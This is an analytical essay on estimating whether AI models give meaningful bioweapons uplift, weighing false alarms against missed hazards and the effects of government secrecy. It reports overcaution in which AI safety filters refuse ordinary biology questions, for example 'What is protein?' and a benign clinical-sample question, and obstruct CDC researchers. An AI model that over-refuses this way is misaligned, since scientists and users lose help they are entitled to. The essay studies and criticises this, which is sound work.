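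After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Experts had already underestimated AI on the Virology Capabilities Test. They may have overcorrected after the laboratory trial, but no known published trial has repeated it with 2026 models.

The delay is partly practical. METR says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict results in laboratory work.

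### Forecasts by cleared and uncleared experts

In the laboratory trial, a group of experts and forecasters overestimated uplift for particular tasks, users and models. If most of the biosecurity experts and virologists worked only from open sources, as they may have, the result would count against the claim that uncleared experts systematically underestimate uplift. But Parry and colleagues did not report who held a clearance, and some biosecurity experts may well have had one. The trial also had no forecasts from a group known to have had access to classified information, so it cannot show whether cleared experts would have done better or worse.

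Adding such a group to the next trial would take few extra resources. Before the results came out, specialists who had read classified files on biological weapons programmes would answer the same questions as colleagues with similar training who had not. If threat inflation shapes what cleared experts believe, they should predict more uplift than their colleagues. If they mainly remember how often trained teams failed, they should predict lower success rates both with and without AI, and probably less uplift in percentage points. Their forecasts would have to be anonymous, so that fear of blame did not inflate them.

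The number of forecasters would matter as much as the number of novices. Virologists' median forecast for the AI group differed from the rest of the panel's by 20 points, but with 17 virologists the p-value was 0.065. Detecting a smaller difference between cleared and uncleared specialists would take a larger panel, but few people have both the clearance and the laboratory training.

Such a comparison would also not test secret knowledge. Most participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues thought that success at the harmless tasks would correlate with the ability to construct an influenza virus. A cleared expert might know why it would not, or why the harmless version is harder than the real one. The trial would measure how well each group predicts beginners' success at growing cells, but it would not resolve their disagreement about the weapon. For nuclear weapons, there is no known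 published trial of this kind with harmless materials.

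## What each error costs when deciding on a release

AI companies cannot wait for trials to settle which experts are right, so they have to act on estimates that may be biased. The damage from a biased estimate depends on how serious a mistake in each direction would be, and on how close the true risk is to the level at which the decision would change.

### The decision rule

Suppose a company must either restrict a model or release it freely. Let p be the probability that the model gives serious uplift, meaning enough that the company would restrict the model if it knew. A false alarm costs F and a missed hazard costs M. Restricting is a mistake only if there is no serious uplift, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Releasing is a mistake only if there is, so its expected loss is p × M. Restricting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

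Restrict if p > F / (F + M)

An expert who warns more readily because they fear blame applies the same rule but counts only the consequences for themselves, whereas whoever decides on a release should consider the consequences for everyone.

In an invented example, F is 1 and M is 99, so the threshold is 1%. The true probability in the table is what an unbiased assessor would estimate from all the evidence.

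| True probability | Biased estimate | Decision | Expected loss if restricted | Expected loss if released | Loss caused by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% (doubled) | Release | 0.999 | 0.099 | none |
| 0.6% | 1.2% (doubled) | Restrict | 0.994 | 0.594 | 0.40 |
| 1.5% | 0.75% (halved) | Release | 0.985 | 1.485 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% (halved) | Restrict | 0.900 | 9.900 | none |

The assessors in the first and last rows are as biased as the other two, but they reach the right decision because the true probability is far from the threshold. Doubling an estimate changes the decision only when the true probability is between 0.5% and 1%, and halving it does so only between 1% and 2%. If cleared experts doubled every probability and uncleared experts halved it, they would disagree about a release only when the true probability was between 0.5% and 2%.

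With larger errors, the possible losses from overestimating and underestimating differ more. The loss from a needless restriction can never exceed F, so an assessor who overestimates tenfold causes a loss of at most 0.9 on any one decision. One who underestimates tenfold could release a model with a true probability of almost 10%, at a loss of nearly 9. But overestimates could still cause a larger total loss if most models are fairly safe. Suppose the true probability is 0.2% for twenty models and 5% for one. The assessor who overestimates tenfold restricts all twenty safe models, at a total loss of 16, while the one who underestimates tenfold releases the dangerous model, at a loss of 4.

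### Whether a large M can justify anything

A critic can object that nobody knows how to quantify M, and that a large enough value justifies almost any restriction. If a missed hazard is 999,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in a million. No expert could honestly say that the risk from a capable model is below that, so the company would restrict every model regardless of the assessment.

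M should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If nine out of ten attackers could get equally good help from another model, M in the example falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises to about 9%. (An assessor who has already measured uplift against those other models should not make this deduction again.) F should include everything that a restriction takes away. An anonymous biologist argues in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that strong claims about biological risk, made on weak public evidence, could bring regulation that holds back the discovery of new therapies. This political prediction may be wrong, but either error could lead to deaths.

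Someone who believes that M is enormous will still restrict nearly everything. The best reply to the objection is that estimates should stay unbiased and caution should go into the threshold, where people can argue about it. If an assessor reports 0.6% and a company restricts anything above 0.5%, a critic can dispute the 0.5% without a clearance or any knowledge of microbiology. If the assessor raises 0.6% to 1.2% to be safe, the caution is hidden in a number that may rest on secret evidence. An unbiased estimate can also be used for other decisions where mistakes have different consequences.

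Companies rarely say how much risk they accept, which makes this kind of argument difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk, often because its policy used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. When a company sets no explicit tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders have to infer both its risk estimate and its threshold from that single decision.

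### Caution counted twice

Suppose the true probability is 0.3%, and the assessor multiplies it by four as a safety margin and reports 1.2%. The company's 1% threshold already accounts for the severity of a missed hazard. Because the reported figure exceeds that threshold, the company restricts the model, at an unnecessary expected loss of 0.7. The safety margin effectively lowers the threshold to 0.25%, which would be right only if M were 399, a value nobody at the company chose.

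The effect grows with the number of people who raise the estimate. If a specialist, a manager and an agency each double it, the effective threshold falls to 0.125%, as if M were 799. Fear of blame could lead cleared experts to inflate the estimate, but a cautious university biologist could do so too.

Inflated estimates can lead to missed hazards, because a company that suspects inflation may discount honest estimates too. If it divides every estimate by four, an honest assessor's 1.5% becomes 0.375%, and the company releases a model it should have restricted.

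Published advice makes it easy to double-count safety margins. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds at "highly conservative levels". It also suggests that a developer could require the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift, rather than the average, to fall below the threshold. For some hazards, it recommends ignoring a model's safeguards, because users can often get round them. A developer that did all three would add a margin at each stage.

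Using more than one margin is reasonable if each covers a different uncertainty, such as a small trial in one case and an unreliable filter in another. If p already allows for what the trial left uncertain, a developer who also uses the upper bound counts that uncertainty twice. The choice between the best estimate and the upper bound can matter a lot. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the best estimate of uplift was slightly negative, but the upper end of the interval was about 7 percentage points. When an interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study, which reduces the uncertainty instead of adding another allowance for it.

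### Safeguards as a third choice

Companies can also release a model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Suppose the filter causes users a loss of 0.1, whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents 90% of the harm from a missed hazard. With F and M as before, releasing with the filter is the best of the three choices when p is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. The two assessors in the table who decided wrongly because they doubled 0.6% or halved 1.5% would both choose the filter and be right. An effective safeguard that causes users little loss can therefore make the dispute over bias matter much less. If the filter prevents only half the harm, the range shrinks to 0.2% to 1.8%.

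In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which are stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy required these protections for any model that reached a danger threshold or that Anthropic could not show was well below one. Anthropic had been able to show this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

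This is close to keeping the estimate unbiased and setting a cautious threshold. Anthropic did not justify the safeguards by claiming that Opus 4 was dangerous. It also limited the harm from a possible false alarm by aiming the filters at extended help with weapons work rather than single facts that anyone could look up, although it admitted that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. The company said it could remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

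### The thresholds of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic has placed several models between CB-1 and CB-2. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again treated the model as reaching CB-1, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2.

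The evidence on Mythos 5.2 included two exercises in which specialists used the model on stand-in research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or important. The time savings depend on people's guesses about what they could have done without AI, and participants in the laboratory trial had guessed poorly.

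In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks serious uplift is unlikely or has set a high bar for calling uplift serious. In an outside review of the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

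A threshold can also change while the estimates stay the same. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. In 2026 Anthropic changed it to a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The company calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. An unbiased assessor could put the same model above the old threshold and below the new one.

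Crossing the CB-2 line matters less because Anthropic also restricts models below it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore use one estimate of the model's abilities to decide both how to restrict Fable and who gets Mythos. A vetted medical laboratory loses more from a restriction than an ordinary user does and is less likely to misuse the model, so giving it access is the better choice. If Anthropic had inflated the estimate to justify Fable's filters, that would also have counted against giving the laboratory Mythos.

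### What false alarms have cost

Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the model at first passed almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. The day after the launch, a journalist set off the filter by asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's defence, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, was that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", which amounts to arguing that M is large.

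iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that Anthropic expected the filters for biology, chemistry and hacking to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show how unevenly the filters affect different users. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the filter blocked nearly all of them, most users would never notice it, but a biologist could almost never use the new model for work.

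In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company tested whether the new filter still caught harmful requests. If it caught all those the old one had, at least that share of the earlier interruptions had prevented nothing. Anthropic reduced false alarms by improving its filter, without changing its estimate of the danger.

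Releasing the model with the cruder filter could still have been right. In June, Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also on thezvi, that without a filter that fired 5% of the time, users would realistically have had no access to the stronger model. The harm from a false alarm should be measured against what users would otherwise have had. By that standard, Fable's early users gained a better model for most of their work and were no worse off on biology questions.

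Professional biologists have benefited least from the improvements. After the August change, Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it could not be used for some drug development. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme for biology, developed with the US government. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocked most biology research tasks.

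*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), published on bede.im, describes a researcher's test of several models on a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored Opus 5's answer at 75%. He gave 85% to the best answers from two of the open models, one of which cost five cents to generate.

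That was only one question with one judge, but it shows that a refusal can hinder a scientist without stopping an attacker, since either could have got the same information from a free model. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 could give attackers capabilities they could not find elsewhere. That may be true of its most advanced help, but its filters also covered work that other models did well.

In the most serious reported case, Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The report does not say how long they were delayed or whether anyone was harmed. It does show that F can be large when biological knowledge is most urgently needed, so a company that uses one average value for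 F will set some restrictions too tightly.

The clearest measurement of how much safeguards impair legitimate use comes from safeguards against hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side, although they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because its hacking safeguards interfered with tasks that did not involve hacking. A similar comparison on ordinary biology tasks would estimate part of F for weapons safeguards.

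A false alarm can also delay a release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking, and released Fable 5, which had similar abilities, about two months later. Some of that time went into building the safeguards that made the release possible, so a false alarm doesn't explain the whole delay.

### Why open weights are hard to take back

Companies can sometimes catch a hazard after release that they missed before it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, which it could do because the model ran on its own computers. These cases don't show how many others the company missed, or how much Claude would have helped anyone build a weapon.

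A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up that control. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they ask, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Raman and colleagues note that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model or return to an earlier version, but cannot take back an open one once people have copies.

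Publishing a model's weights raises M in the decision rule, because a mistake lasts longer. Suppose the M of 99 in the example assumes that a company notices the hazard and withdraws the model after three months, and that harm accumulates steadily. If people could keep using an open model for five years, M would be 1,980 and the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.05%. A company with an unbiased estimate of 0.6% should then offer the model through its own service but not publish the weights. A false alarm is easier to undo, because a developer that withholds the weights can publish them later.

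An open release can still be the right decision. F is also higher for open models, because withholding them would take away tools like those that answered the biologist's question, and M is lower if similar weights are already in circulation. Raman and colleagues still suggest a stricter limit for open models, perhaps halfway to the abilities of a human expert. Checks before release, such as the voluntary 30-day preview in Executive Order 14409, also matter more when nobody can correct the decision afterwards.

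Theft could make a closed model's release equally hard to reverse, because a thief could use the weights without the company's safeguards. The protections for Opus 4 therefore included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, Anthropic expects such limits to make it very difficult to copy them out before someone notices.

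## What each error costs in public trust

A needless restriction or a careless release can also change how people respond to the next assessment. If they ignore a later warning that is correct, the earlier mistake contributes to the harm. People can lose trust when a warning proves false, when officials miss or deny a danger, and when officials announce a judgement that outsiders cannot check. No known study has measured trust after a mistaken estimate of AI weapons uplift, so the evidence comes from other subjects, such as tornadoes, food safety and the Iraq war.

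### Warnings that prove false

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in places where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. People there may have stopped taking shelter, but the researchers did not observe how anyone responded to the warnings.

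Surveys have found a weaker effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People may not lose trust over false alarms they don't notice. False alarms about weapons uplift would be even harder to notice, because years without an attack could mean either that the danger was never real or that the safeguards worked.

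In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice that was sometimes a false alarm. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

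Stating a probability could matter even more for weapons, because acting on unlikely threats guarantees many false alarms. Suppose an unbiased expert warns about twenty hazards, each with an independent 5% chance of being real. There is a 36% chance that none of them is real. If that happened, people who had heard only that each hazard was "dangerous" might accuse the expert of exaggerating, while people who had heard "5%" could see that the record was unsurprising.

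The false warning about Iraq's weapons reduced trust, though it is hard to say in whom. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the Bush administration had deliberately misled the public about those weapons rose from 31% in mid-2003 to 50% in April 2005. That question was about deception by politicians, and an honest mistake by specialists might do less damage. Many Americans also did not accept that the warning was false. In a July 2006 Harris poll, half said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the war began, up from 36% in February 2005.

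The intelligence failure over Iraq may also have made people doubt a later warning that was correct. In August 2013, British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Iraq had "poisoned" public opinion, and then lost a vote on military action by 285 to 272. UN inspectors soon confirmed the use of sarin. But some MPs accepted the evidence and still opposed an attack, so the vote does not show how many disbelieved the intelligence.

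### Dangers that officials missed or denied

For years, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of "mad cow disease". In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the public had felt betrayed and that confidence in government statements about risk had suffered. It also found that the government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had worried about causing an alarmist overreaction. An AI developer that honestly underestimated uplift and campaigned to reassure people could lose trust in the same way.

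Psychologists have argued that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news stories about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. They expected bad news to lower their trust more than good news would raise it. However, these were only predictions, and a story about an accident is more dramatic than one about a year without accidents.

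A false alarm can damage trust as much as a missed hazard, or more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people an automated aid for spotting faults in a system while they did another task. Some of the aids gave false alarms and others missed faults. False alarms made people less likely to respond to the alarm and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent, while missed faults seemed to reduce only their willingness to rely on its silence. But a missed fault in a laboratory task is trivial compared with a missed weapon, and the public would probably remember one catastrophe more than many false alarms.

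### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

Governments often try to restore trust by releasing documents with the sensitive parts blacked out. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, and nine undergraduates ran two experiments on how readers respond to such documents (Dartmouth, 2016). They used the explosion of TWA Flight 800 near New York in 1996. The official explanation is that a mixture of fuel vapour and air ignited, but a conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile.

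The researchers recruited about 2,500 Americans online for each experiment and had them all read an overview of the crash. They then randomly assigned participants to read either nothing more or three documents supporting the official explanation. Some of those who read the documents saw ordinary text, and others saw black marks that made the text look censored. The marks hid no information, so both groups of readers learned the same facts.

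Belief in the conspiracy theory was more common among people who saw the black marks. Reading the ordinary documents reduced belief compared with reading none, but the marks weakened or removed that benefit. Dartmouth does not report the size of the effect, and experiments this large can detect small effects. If the participants were split equally among the three groups and about half believed the theory, a gap of five percentage points between two groups would have been statistically significant.

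In the experiments, censored documents were less persuasive than complete ones, which a government cannot publish if they describe how to make a weapon. The experiments did not show that releasing a censored document is worse than releasing nothing, although the result is often taken to mean that redacted documents fuel conspiracy theories. A summary written for the public might avoid the problem because it would have no black marks, but Nyhan and colleagues did not test one.

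Participants in the experiments by Travers and colleagues, by contrast, had a higher opinion of a paper when they were told it had been secret. This may be because they could read the whole paper, whereas Nyhan's readers thought somebody was hiding part of the evidence. Secrecy might therefore give an assessment more authority among officials who can read it and less among everyone else.

### The halt to public reports in June 2026

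In early June 2026, White House officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which created the classified tests of hacking ability. They also told the unit to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report. The unit kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

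TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House defends secrecy on the grounds that tests related to national security could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified information either. There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A published score could tell an attacker which model to use, and published questions could reveal which technical problems worry the evaluators. Both reasons are weaker for a general conclusion, such as a finding that a model adds little to what people can already do.

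Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser in support of a role for the NSA, but asked them to let the unit publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the unit's earlier reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the halt. He also complained that the unit no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had told it to do so where appropriate. In the same month, Senator Mark Warner's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators asking how the government judged a model's risk to national security (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration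 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

The halt was only partial. In July the unit published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of another Chinese model, followed six days later. In October the unit, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The unit published its draft on measuring uplift in November, two weeks after ABC News reported that the unit had stopped publishing research.

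The unit is therefore still publishing methods and guidance, but both of its known model assessments since the halt are of Chinese models. Publishing mainly about foreign competitors gives the public little evidence of whether the government overestimates or underestimates the danger from American models. It also gives people reason to suspect that officials publish only what suits them, even if their private assessments are sound.

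The testing framework is also secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies in September to obtain it. Allen writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether participation is voluntary in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework.

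### Outside assessors with secure facilities

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the director of the NSA alone both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Daniel Remler, quoted in a commentary by the think tank CNAS (2026), called it "a mystery" that the Commerce Department's unit was not at least co-leading the process.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this extra review would take time and money, but considers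 this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a separate Federation proposal, recommends a new research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department.

Outside assessors could catch technical errors and would make it harder for one official to adjust the standard to fit a preferred answer. They might be less likely to catch a bias that most cleared experts share, because they too would hold clearances and depend on the Defense Department for work. If their findings also stayed secret, the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one. By early December 2026, the government had not publicly adopted the proposal.

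### Ways to check a secret judgement

Several other methods would give outsiders some evidence without publishing weapons information. They differ in how much they would reveal about the direction of bias.

| Method | What outsiders would see | What it would reveal about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel of cleared and uncleared experts | Each group's average estimate | Whether access raises or lowers estimates |
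| Published reasoning with details removed | Baseline, assumptions and threshold | Which assumptions make an estimate high or low |
| Forecasts recorded for later scoring | Forecasts and outcomes | Whether each group's forecasts were too high or too low |
| Declassification after a set time | The original estimate and its evidence | Whether past estimates were too high or too low, if the truth is known |

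A mixed panel would work best if its members wrote down their estimates before meeting, because uncleared members might defer to colleagues who had seen classified information. The government could then give some of the uncleared members access and ask them all again. If the average estimate of uplift rose from 2 points to 5 among those given access and stayed the same among the other uncleared members, the 3-point increase would be the effect of access. The panel could not say whether 2 or 5 was closer to the truth. The bird flu advisory board could have collected similar evidence in 2012 by recording its members' estimates immediately before and after their classified briefing.

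Software might let outsiders check a panel's calculations without seeing its secrets. NIST has an agreement with OpenMined, which makes tools for analysing data that its owners keep private. The agreement concerns intellectual property and privacy, not weapons secrets, but a similar system could let a statistician compare cleared and uncleared experts' estimates while seeing only the averages.

Publishing the reasoning that isn't secret would let outsiders dispute it. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese AI models that made its findings and recommendations public and put other material in a classified annex. An uplift assessment could also publish the estimated chances of success with and without AI, the kind of user it assumed, and the number of experts who disagreed, while withholding the technical steps. Readers could then see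 whether a high uplift estimate came from a low baseline. But officials would choose what to leave out, as they did in the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate.

Recording forecasts is the most direct test, because it lets people compare estimates with outcomes. An agency could keep a forecast secret but publish a digital fingerprint of it, which is a string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a document. When the agency later released the forecast, anyone could confirm that it had not changed. The document would need to include some random text, because otherwise outsiders could discover a short forecast by trying every percentage. The forecasts would have to address questions that will have a clear answer, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory trial or when a model will pass a certain test.

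Establishing a bias would take many forecasts. Suppose cleared experts made 100 independent forecasts that averaged 30%, and 20 of the events happened. They would have overestimated by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. If uncleared experts answered the same questions and averaged 15%, they would have underestimated by 5 points, which could easily be chance. Even a clear result might not apply to real weapons.

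Declassification could eventually show what cleared experts believed and why. The White House's 2009 order declassifies many records automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Restricted Data has no automatic release date. The bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment is still secret after nearly sixty years. Even 25 years would be far too slow to correct a bias that affects current AI model releases. A government could instead commit to publishing its probability estimates after two or three years and keep the technical evidence secret for longer.
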